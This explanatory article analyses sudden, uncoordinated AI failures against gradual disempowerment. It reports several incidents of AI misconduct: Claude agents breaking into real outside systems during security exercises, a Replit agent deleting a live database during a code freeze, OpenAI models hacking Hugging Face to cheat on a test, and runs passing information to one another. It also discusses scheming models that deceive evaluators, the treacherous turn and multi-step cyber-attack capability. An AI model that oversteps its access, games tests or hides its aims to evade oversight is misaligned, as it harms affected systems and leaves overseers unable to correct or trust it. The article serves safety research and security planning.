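# Sudden and uncoordinated AI failures and what they mean for security planning

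## What do "sudden" and "uncoordinated" mean for an AI failure?

A sudden and uncoordinated AI failure is one in which a single running copy of an AI model does serious harm faster than people can notice and respond, while the other copies keep working normally. The copy may do harm because someone ordered it to, because it misread a command, or for reasons nobody ever works out. Most discussions of rogue AI instead describe every copy turning on its operators at once, usually after a long period of secret preparation.

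In spring 2026, AI researcher David Scott Krueger, founder of the non-profit Evitable, wrote in *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* that if an AI far more capable than any human goes rogue, it "matters a lot" whether one copy does so or all of them. The same holds for much weaker systems, because an operator who has to stop only one program can still rely on the others.

### Models, instances and agents

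A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer fixes during training. The developer then loads those weights onto many computers and starts a separate run, called an instance, for each conversation or task. Each instance has its own record of what it has done and has no access to what other instances are doing unless someone connects them. All the instances share the same weights, but they receive different inputs, and most models generate text partly at random, so even two instances given an identical request can produce different results.

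In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for model instances that had reached the open internet during tests. The transcripts were written records of model runs from sources such as safety tests and training.

An agent is an instance that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, rather than only answering questions. In a March 2026 piece for Fortune, Krueger wrote that a chatbot responds when somebody types, while an agent acts by itself and could do anything a person could do on a computer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, likewise distinguishes agents from earlier systems because "they can act, with direct effects on their environment". A chatbot's bad advice causes damage only if a person follows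 it, but an agent can cause the damage itself, possibly before anyone reads the log.

### Misalignment and scheming

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers or users did not intend. Pursuing unintended goals is rather different behaviour from using unintended methods.

Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model follows a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Its case studies include an agent altering records and an agent hiding a code change.

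The clearest cases of AI models pursuing an assigned goal by harmful means are four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic published its assessment of them in September 2026. Every instance was still trying to solve its assigned exercise, and the company found no goal beyond that. It faulted the models for recklessness, meaning they were willing to press on with a task even when this could lead to harm, and for biased reasoning, meaning they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The finding about goals deserves some caution because it relies partly on the models' own written reasoning. Anthropic had already had to retreat from an earlier statement about Claude's beliefs that it had based on what Claude wrote.

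An agent can overstep its limits without a hostile purpose. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how autonomous agents lose control, reports that this can happen even when the task is legitimate and the agent could have solved it within the rules.

Scheming is narrower than misalignment because it also requires concealment. A scheming model hides aims that it knows its developers would reject, until it can act on them. *Without specific countermeasures* describes an early version of the idea through an imaginary model named Alex. Alex knows that it is a model in training and understands its designers' thinking well. The designers make systematic mistakes when they judge its work, so deceit sometimes earns Alex a better score than honesty. While humans remain in charge, Alex's best policy is to look safe at all times and to manipulate people when that helps it. The Claude incidents lacked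 the concealment that scheming requires, since Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

### Speed and coordination are separate questions

How fast does the harm arrive, and do the instances act together? Writers often merge these. A story in which all copies strike at once answers both questions in one stroke, and it is easy to come away thinking that fast failures must be coordinated ones. They need not be. All four combinations are possible:

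- Fast and uncoordinated: in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. *The Missing Boundary* lists the case among its sources.
- Fast and coordinated: in a scenario from *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), agents fall into a coordinated scramble for resources and drain an energy supply or a financial market before people can step in.
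- Slow and uncoordinated: people depend on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to manage without them, another scenario from *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*.
- Slow and coordinated: a misaligned agent that helps to build its own successor sabotages the successor's safety tests, and the successor does the same for the next model. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls this a "misalignment cycle".

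Of these, only the Replit deletion actually happened. The others are scenarios, and the misalignment cycle is the hardest to classify. It is coordinated if each model knowingly carries on its predecessor's plan, but not if each one merely inherits a fault that nobody caught.

Unlike its fast counterpart, a slow and uncoordinated failure generally involves many instances, each doing something that looks tolerable on its own. Gradual harm accumulates over months or years through many smaller effects, and a single instance will seldom last long enough to cause it because a run usually ends within hours or days.

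### Three senses of "sudden"

People use "sudden" to describe how bad behaviour begins, how quickly harm follows, or how somebody finds out. An incident can be sudden in one of these senses but not the others.

Sudden onset means the behaviour starts with no earlier trace. Scheming does not fit this well, since a schemer has had its aims for some time and only the open act is new. Krueger describes two routes that fit better. A model may think for longer in real use than it ever did in testing, and conclude that its values do not call for obeying humans. Or it may meet a situation unlike any before and think of an option it had never considered. In both cases, an inspector would have found no plot the day before, because there was only a latent potential for the behaviour, which Krueger considers "fundamentally hard to test for".

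The case for both routes rests on analogies with people, such as a busy parent who gets a few weeks alone, starts to question everything and quits their job. Krueger reports no experiment, and only evidence about models can settle whether they change their minds in this way. The argument does establish the more modest point that a clean record is weaker evidence of safety when the conditions that would trigger the behaviour have never come up.

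A failure is sudden, in the sense that matters here, if it goes from no visible harm to serious harm faster than people can notice and respond. Suddenness therefore depends partly on the people overseeing the system. Suppose an agent takes two minutes to delete a set of customer records. This is a sudden failure if the company's staff only check the logs each morning. The same model attempting the same deletion would be only a nuisance at a company that holds every bulk deletion for an hour until a person approves it.

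A failure can also seem sudden because it is discovered suddenly, long after it happened. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and it stopped all such tests the same day, when it saw that Claude might have reached the internet. The earliest incidents found in that first review dated from April, but in August the company found another from January. Anthropic later reported that each of the runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Records of about a day of activity had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. An incident like this seems to come without warning mainly because nobody looked at the signs. Even ten hours is a long time in computer security, and a person watching the run could have intervened.

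### Uncoordinated, correlated and coordinated failure

Suppose a bank runs ten copies of a trading program, each with its own account. If one copy misreads a garbled price and sells everything it holds while the other nine carry on as usual, the failure is uncoordinated.

On another morning the exchange sends out a price in an unfamiliar format. All ten copies misread it in the same way and sell, without exchanging messages or following a plan. The failure is correlated because the copies share a defect and received the same trigger.

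In a coordinated failure, the copies communicate or act on a shared plan. For example, they might agree to sell at noon, when the market is thin and the person on duty is at lunch. The bank could easily mistake this for a correlated failure if it looked only at the trading record. It could tell the two apart by reading the copies' messages, if it kept them. But copies can also share a plan without sending messages, if each one sells because it expects the others to reason as it does and sell too.

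If each of the bank's ten copies has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one copy fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If instead the only cause of failure is a shared defect with a 1 percent chance of being triggered each day, the chance of any failure drops to 1 percent, but all ten copies fail together. The average number of failed copies per day is 0.1 in both cases, so a bank that tracked only the average could not tell them apart. It would keep a reserve large enough for one bad account, which would not cover the loss of all ten. The probability of coordinated failure can't be calculated this simply, because the copies can choose when to fail.

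Real incidents include both uncoordinated failures and ones in which instances communicated. In one of the four Claude incidents, four separate runs of the same test attacked the same real company. Anthropic found no coordination between them. Sharing a model, a set of instructions and a faulty test environment was enough to produce the same failure. Counting the runs as four independent failures would exaggerate how many different things went wrong, but counting them as one would hide the fact that the fault repeats. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on incidents from May 2026 that involved "cross-sample communication", where separate runs passed information to one another.

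*AI might surprise itself by going rogue* describes two ways many copies could go rogue at nearly the same time. A news event that most copies learn about could trigger them all, which would be a correlated failure. Or one copy could reach an insight about its values and tell the rest, which would be a coordinated failure. Coordinated failure is so worrying because of how many AI systems could take part. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with no more than human ability could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they worked together. A lone instance has no such advantage, and the danger it poses depends on how capable it is and what it can access.

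### Earlier classifications

Researchers had sorted AI disasters along similar lines before agents were widely used. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compares seven well-known stories of how AI systems with undesirable goals might come to make the most important decisions about the future. It tells them apart by three variables: speed, whether one system takes over or many, and what goals the misaligned systems pursue. In the classic fast story, a single system becomes superintelligent in a world otherwise like today's. In another fast story, "Flash Economy", several systems become superintelligent over a few months and agree to divide the Earth among themselves.

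Clarke and Martin's variables are close to the ones used here, but not identical. They used "speed" to mean a sudden jump in what AI can do, not the time between a failure and its harm, so even a slow scenario can include a fast failure. In one of theirs, systems improve gradually for years and then fail in a rapid cascade. They also counted distinct AI systems, while the question about instances concerns copies of a single model. They listed how similar the systems are and whether they cooperate as further variables, and left these for later work.

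More recent writing tends to use the phrase "loss of control", but there is no settled view of what it covers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sought a definition policymakers could use and found significant differences even between two documents that came out of large expert consultations. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes one proposal to rank cases by severity and duration, and objects that such work never defines control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to "one or more" systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That wording includes a single system but does not distinguish that case from one involving many.

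*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classifies loss-of-control incidents by cause. In adversarial incidents an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control, and in accidental ones humans lose control for structural reasons. The paper recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidental incidents and escalating countermeasures for adversarial ones. But in the first minutes of a fast failure, responders may see only that one instance is doing something it should not, and may not yet be able to tell which kind of incident it is.

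## Why do some researchers expect harm to build up gradually?

In several well-known accounts of AI catastrophe, people hand over one task after another because AI does the work better or more cheaply, and some years later find they can no longer steer the economy or their own governments. No system breaks out or attacks anyone, and most do roughly what their owners asked throughout.

Some researchers who expect gradual harm also worry about sudden failure. Krueger, for example, argues that a single copy of a model could go rogue without warning, but he also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could lose control slowly.

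### Goals that are easy to measure

AI researcher Paul Christiano described one way harm could build up gradually in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would be good for the country is much harder by trial and error, because nobody can score the result in the short term. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to get better at persuading Bob much faster than at informing him.

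When a goal is hard to measure, institutions use a measurable stand-in. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its police force and judges the system by how many complaints residents make. Complaints fall at first because patrols go where people need them. Once the easy gains run out, the system can still reduce complaints by lengthening the form or keeping residents from hearing about police mistakes. The city notices and adds a survey on how safe people feel, but a false sense of security raises the score as well as a justified one. Christiano expects law enforcement to end up hiding its failures and manipulating citizens. He tells similar stories about companies that chase profit and investors whose advisers only make them feel influential.

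For a while, people can fix the measures. But as the systems grow more complex, designing a better measure becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then make the repairs by trial and error too, which requires another measurable goal. Large reform efforts eventually have to contend with the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple targets. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

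Many people really would get richer for a time, so much of what they saw would be good news. Many would also vaguely sense that something was wrong, and populist movements would demand reform without a clear idea of what to change. Experts would disagree about whether things were getting better or worse, partly because the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano thinks there may be no single point when most people agree that things have gone badly wrong.

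Harm can build up this way without any AI system scheming. The police system in the example deceives residents only because deception raises the score its owners chose, and it has no secret aim to pursue later. The systems don't need to coordinate either, because each one pursues its own target. Christiano introduces AI systems that seek influence for its own sake only in the second part of the essay, which ends in sudden breakdown.

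A slow process could still end violently. One commenter objected that the essay's wording leads readers to picture a future without robot armies. The commenter argued that AI systems with bad goals would by then control or build the military force people would need to resist them.

Christiano relies on reasoning rather than measurements, and his story depends on two important conditions. Developers must have failed to make AI systems that try to do what their operators want, and AI must spread widely through the economy before it becomes extremely capable. Christiano writes that if progress is fast enough, he expects something closer to the familiar picture of a powerful system that takes its creators by surprise.

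### Small shocks and a final trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by an AI far more capable than any human. An accumulative catastrophe starts with smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

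Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids and communications.

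Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that manipulation had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with trouble at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Before the blackouts, an observer would have seen separate problems with partial recoveries in between. Kasirzadeh draws this path as a zigzag, in which conditions sometimes improve while the whole system becomes more fragile. Nobody stops the decline because different experts handle each problem with different methods, and no one assesses the combined effect. She calls this "the risk fragmentation problem". Each shock also leaves society less able to correct itself before the next one.

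In this story, criminals, companies and governments supply much of the bad intent, and no AI needs to hide its aims. The harms reinforce one another through society without the AI systems sharing a plan. The final cyberattack is orchestrated, but under Kasirzadeh's general definition even a modest disturbance could trigger the collapse of a society that is already fragile enough.

In her account, harm builds up over decades until an attack causes sudden blackouts. The build-up explains why society can't recover, whereas a sturdier society might repair its grids after the same attack and carry on. A sudden failure in one AI agent could also be the trigger, and the damage would then depend largely on the earlier build-up.

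Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities for the scenario and says that calculating them would take new methods. She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

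Bales (2025) makes a related argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, but is more open about its assumptions. The paper considers AI harms that together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. For example, an engineered disease would kill more people if disinformation had already led them to ignore health advice. Bales assumes, without defending these assumptions, that no single actor dominates the world, that people with AI tools can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent has limitless goals. The assumption about pace matters most here, because if change comes too fast for people to respond, a single abrupt failure could do its damage before smaller harms have had time to combine.

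### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. If AI can fill those roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people.

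The paper sketches an economic path on which wages rise at first and later collapse as AI takes over the remaining work. People who earn less also have less say, as customers, in what companies produce. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and another co-author, doubts that owning the machines would solve this problem. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in August 2025, he pointed to the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud concedes that he has no conclusive argument that people couldn't live off a small share of the machine economy forever.

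Governments also come under less pressure. A state that can tax AI businesses depends less on taxing its citizens' incomes, and one with automated security forces depends less on the loyalty of soldiers. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because the states needed them.

Cultural change may be the hardest to notice. As AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and increasingly communicate with one another, ideas can spread even if they don't serve people well. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may never feel this as a loss, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. The claim is hard to test because people could be content whether the outcome was good or bad.

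These changes also undermine the obvious remedies. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit describes conversations about the paper. People who hear that AI might take away human economic power often answer that the state will redistribute the money. When they are told that the state might also stop needing its citizens, they turn to culture and democratic institutions. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all these safeguards weaken at once when society relies less on people.

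Duvenaud expects the early years to feel good because goods and services get cheaper and politicians with AI advisers may represent voters better. He then expects voters to fear for their jobs and back candidates who promise to protect them, but those candidates will have no workable way to slow automation while other countries press ahead. People can therefore see the problem and still fail to stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* likewise describes a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational for whoever makes them.

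The process doesn't require AIs to scheme or coordinate, and Duvenaud says it could happen even if every AI does exactly what it's told. In Christiano's story, by contrast, alignment has failed.

Critics doubt that the danger can be separated so completely from misalignment. The sceptical post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says its author has not heard a version of the story that doesn't depend crucially on misalignment, disempowers everyone rather than leaving a few people in charge, and is about as plausible as a power-seeking AI or an AI-assisted coup. Duvenaud gives a partial answer from the history of monarchy. Kings with absolute power gradually became figureheads, which suggests that the last people in charge might lose their position too. But kings lost power to other people who wanted it, so the comparison doesn't show that obedient machines would take power from their owners.

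### Slow decline followed by a fast failure

Duvenaud thinks society will most likely get part of the way to gradual disempowerment, and then either alignment will fail or a much faster takeover will happen. Kulveit agrees that the gradual account matters most if a rapid loss of control doesn't come first, and adds that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely.

Slow losses can also speed up. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) compares the process to organised crime taking over a city. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which makes it harder for the city to resist their next move. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt suspect that most existential risks involve such a spiral, although they admit they don't have a tight argument for it.

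### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing a gradual slide into disaster that meets no meaningful opposition. He argues that they include only feedback loops that make things worse and ignore negative feedback, in which societies respond to harm in ways that limit it.

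People act on what they believe a technology will do, so the response can come before the harm. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which a false rumour ruins a healthy bank because customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of mass unemployment could lead to strikes or bans while most people still have jobs.

Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the rural workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development and a 2023 campaign in which a writers' union demanded protection from AI. He can imagine open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and people who lost their jobs to it.

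Change might be uneven or abrupt rather than a steady decline. Development could continue in one region and stall in another, because countries have different labour protections and political systems. Governments could reverse course under public pressure, or a revolt could cause drastic change within weeks. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, a threshold such as the arrival of superhuman AI. The break is strong enough to redirect AI development, and it could come before that threshold is reached.

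The historical evidence gives good reason to expect resistance, but less reason to expect it to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that events could match the gradual accounts for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them, and he doesn't rule out an AI takeover attempt.

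Jedlička's criticism about feedback is only partly fair to Kasirzadeh. The zigzag in her diagram allows for local recoveries, and she raises the possibility of a threshold beyond which negative feedback "can no longer contain an escalating process". But his criticism does apply to the public reaction in her scenario, where riots only add to the damage and nobody organises a movement that changes what happens.

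Duvenaud gave the best available reply to Jedlička's paper a year before it appeared. He expects plenty of conflict. He told 80,000 Hours that if people's only income is a state payment, many of them will become full-time activists, because pressing the government for more money will be the only way left to get ahead. He thinks a state would collapse if 30 or 40 percent of its people had time for full-time activism and it let protest remain as effective as it is today. The state would therefore restrict civil liberties, at little economic cost because it would no longer need people to travel freely to work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect automated security forces to make unrest less effective. On this view, the conflict that Jedlička expects would cause people to lose their remaining political power.

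The force of a backlash depends largely on when it comes. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a mutiny matters to a government that needs its soldiers, so an early backlash would have leverage. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise than earlier groups were. If falling prices keep most people content until machines can replace them, protest will have much less force. Neither side has evidence that settles whether the backlash or the replacement will come first.

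### Monitoring trends and keeping people in control

If the harm comes from many systems over many years, inspecting one model before release won't reveal most of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the protection has to come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

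Kasirzadeh recommends a network of oversight bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would need to know when accumulated disruptions are approaching a dangerous level, but she leaves open what that level is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support people's incomes and their participation in important work.

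Researchers have begun to look for early signs in individual behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI models for cases where a user may form a distorted picture of reality or make value judgements that are not authentically their own. It distinguishes these cases from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and affects whole institutions. A rise in such cases would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't by itself show that society was losing control.

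None of these measures would stop an abrupt failure. The longest run in the Claude incidents lasted about 34 hours, so it could have started and finished more than 60 times between readings of an economic index published every three months. A daily index might miss it too, because one bad run among millions of normal ones barely changes an average. Kasirzadeh therefore proposes separate protection against decisive risks, with central monitoring of advanced AI development and an emergency response that different bodies have agreed on in advance.

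Human control over institutions is also different from control over a running program. A parliament could have full legal authority over AI and still be unable to stop an agent from deleting a hospital's records in two minutes. Keeping people involved in running institutions would help more with recovery. A hospital that had kept paper procedures and staff who knew how to use them could go on treating patients while engineers restored the records.

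## Could serious harm arrive without smaller failures first?

A hospital that had already lost a few files to a faulty agent would probably have good backups by the time an agent deleted everything. Much security planning relies on people learning from small failures before a large one happens. A small failure is called a warning shot if it is visible and survivable and shows that a larger one is possible.

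Serious harm might arrive without warning. A harmful act can go from nearly impossible to easy within a few generations of models. A scheming system can behave well until it is strong enough to succeed. Developers can also fix small failures so promptly that nobody learns what a larger one would look like. However, waiting is risky for a scheming system, and some will misjudge their chances and act too early to succeed.

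### Acts that need every step to work

Suppose a harmful act takes ten steps and one mistake ends the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the act in about 11 percent of its attempts (0.8¹⁰). At 95 percent per step, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, about 90 percent of the time.

| Reliability of each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all ten | Longest chain with at least even odds |
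|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1 step |
| 80% | 3.6 | 11% | 3 steps |
| 95% | 7.6 | 60% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 9.5 | 90% | 68 steps |

The gain from 50 to 80 percent is twice as large as the gain from 80 to 95 percent, but the full act stays rare during the first gain. Someone who counted only completed acts would see very few for a long time and then a great many.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if each step succeeds with probability p, an agent can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. They had useful work in mind, and argued that small gains in accuracy can look like slowing progress on short tests while greatly lengthening the tasks a model can finish. The arithmetic is the same for harmful tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) has a simpler version of this formula, in which the feasible length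 is roughly proportional to the inverse of the error rate, so an agent that makes half as many mistakes per step can complete a task with about twice as many steps.

How abrupt this is depends on how fast error rates fall. In early 2025, the research organisation METR found that the length of task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human would need, was doubling every seven months. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time explained METR's results well. If that is right, the rise from 11 to 90 percent on a fixed task takes about four and a half doublings, or 31 months. Progress has been faster in cybersecurity. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the institute's February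 estimate that the length of cyber task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the same rise takes 21 months.

Steady progress produces a steep climb over two or three years. An attentive developer has time to notice this, but the climb might still be too fast for a power company that plans its equipment a decade ahead.

The climb also includes a long period in which most attempts fail. Nearly nine in ten attempts by the 80 percent agent fail, typically after a few steps, and those steps may leave traces such as a failed login or a half-copied file. Ord calculated that at METR's 2025 rate, agents would reach 99 percent reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50 percent. A threshold therefore removes the warnings only if no agent attempts the act while it is likely to fail, or if nobody notices the attempts.

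### Limits of the arithmetic

The formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task simple enough to check this. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right, but after 15 turns fewer than half of the best model's runs were still correct. Models made mistakes more often as a run went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes led them to make more.

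Models that reason before they answer can complete many more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four, while R1, the version that reasons first, could manage more than 100. A developer could introduce a change like that in a single release, so the length of task that models complete can jump even if the usual trend is smooth.

Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes him as concluding that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". This would make long harmful acts easier than the simple formula suggests, because an agent that got through the early steps would be increasingly likely to finish.

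Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a 10 percent risk. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5 percent. By the thirtieth minute, most of the higher-risk tasks have already failed, so the average among those still running is only about 1.5 percent. The risk seems to fall as the work goes on, even though it stays constant within each task.

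Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps and comparing accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, and much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read. If real attacks behave similarly, a model's reliability on short tests will overstate its chance of completing a long attack. But Zhao used an artificial task and only two models, and an agent that can spot and undo its mistakes would do better than the formula predicts. Multiplying step reliabilities can explain why a jump happens, but it doesn't reliably predict when.

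Researchers have had a similar argument about "emergent abilities", skills that smaller models lack and that seem to appear suddenly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, who suspected that the suddenness came from the scoring. The same models show a sharp jump on a test that credits only perfect answers, but smooth improvement on a measure that gives partial credit. Scoring doesn't explain all of the suddenness, though. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that training runs differing only in their random starting point still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure.

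Under the scoring argument, forecasters can see a jump coming by watching the smooth measure. The argument is less reassuring for potential victims, because harm depends on the all-or-nothing score. An intruder who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to shut down a power station does not cut off the power.

### A jump in hacking skill in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The company said the model was a major advance in finding software weaknesses and in turning known weaknesses into working attacks. Sceptics thought the claim was exaggerated.

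*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, examines the public evidence and combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI found no clear practical gain from Mythos Preview in finding software flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software that its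 maintainers had reportedly already examined with several AI scanners. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this area is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

The gap between the two skills is roughly what we would expect from the ten-step example. Finding a flaw is useful by itself, but an attack works only if all its parts fit together. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, written for Anthropic, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that the model's ability to join the parts into complete attacks was among their greatest concerns.

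Mythos Preview is still an imperfect example of a threshold. The threshold argument assumes that the underlying skill rises steadily and only the final outcome jumps, but Epoch AI's index, which averages many scores, also rose faster than before. Faster progress may explain some of the surprise. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin called himself "50/50" on the question and noted that practical impact can jump hugely even when the graph shows a straight line.

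A test by AISI comes closer to the textbook case. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Average progress rose by only a little over a third, but Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

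The steps were probably not equally hard. If they had been, a model that averaged 16 steps would have finished the whole attack in about a fifth of its attempts, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. A few difficult steps may have stopped it, although with only ten attempts, the result could easily be due to chance. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

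AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. A customer who tracked only new product names would have missed the change.

Anthropic and AISI discovered the jump through tests rather than through an attack. A test can therefore provide early warning, as long as it is hard enough. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's standard set on every attempt, so the set can't measure further progress. AISI said in May that it was too early to tell whether the latest models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster trend.

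OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made a second large leap. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (July 2026) argues that benchmark results had made this ability foreseeable, but not the details of the incident. For adequate warning, developers need to predict both what a model can do and what it will do when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

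### Systems that wait until acting pays

The agent in the ten-step example fails because it lacks skill, but a scheming system might already be able to cause harm and hold back because it expects to achieve more later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While an AI system is weak, its developers can shut it down or change its goals, so it has reason to cooperate whatever it is aiming for. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at recognising this, and its behaviour may improve. Once it is strong enough to resist correction, it no longer needs to fake friendliness, according to *Treacherous Turn*, a reference article on the idea.

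The developers in Bostrom's story carefully test their system in isolation, adjust it and test it again, and its results keep improving. They conclude from this that smarter systems are safer, which is true until the system is smart enough that more intelligence makes it more dangerous.

More testing of the same kind doesn't help much. Suppose developers think a new model has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a 10 percent chance of being clumsy and misbehaving in half of all tests, and a 10 percent chance of being a schemer that always passes. After ten clean tests, the probability that it is clumsy falls to about 0.01 percent, while the probability that it is a schemer rises slightly, to 11 percent. The developers can reasonably stop worrying about clumsiness, but the tests don't distinguish a safe model from a scheming one, because both would pass.

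AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that a system would get that far undetected. His long 2015 review *Superintelligence*, which shares its main title with Bostrom's book, responds to Bostrom's case that advanced AI may be a major threat to humanity's existence. In 2016, Goertzel argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. Some writers call his alternative the "sordid stumble", in which a system with bad values reveals them before it can deceive well.

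Goertzel's argument is strongest for a system that must keep up many false stories under questioning. But a scheming system need not tell many lies. For example, a coding agent that writes good code every day because good code keeps it in use has very little to remember and nothing to cover up. Goertzel also compares two things a system might learn from scratch, but a system that had picked up the wrong aims early in training would only have to learn when not to act on them.

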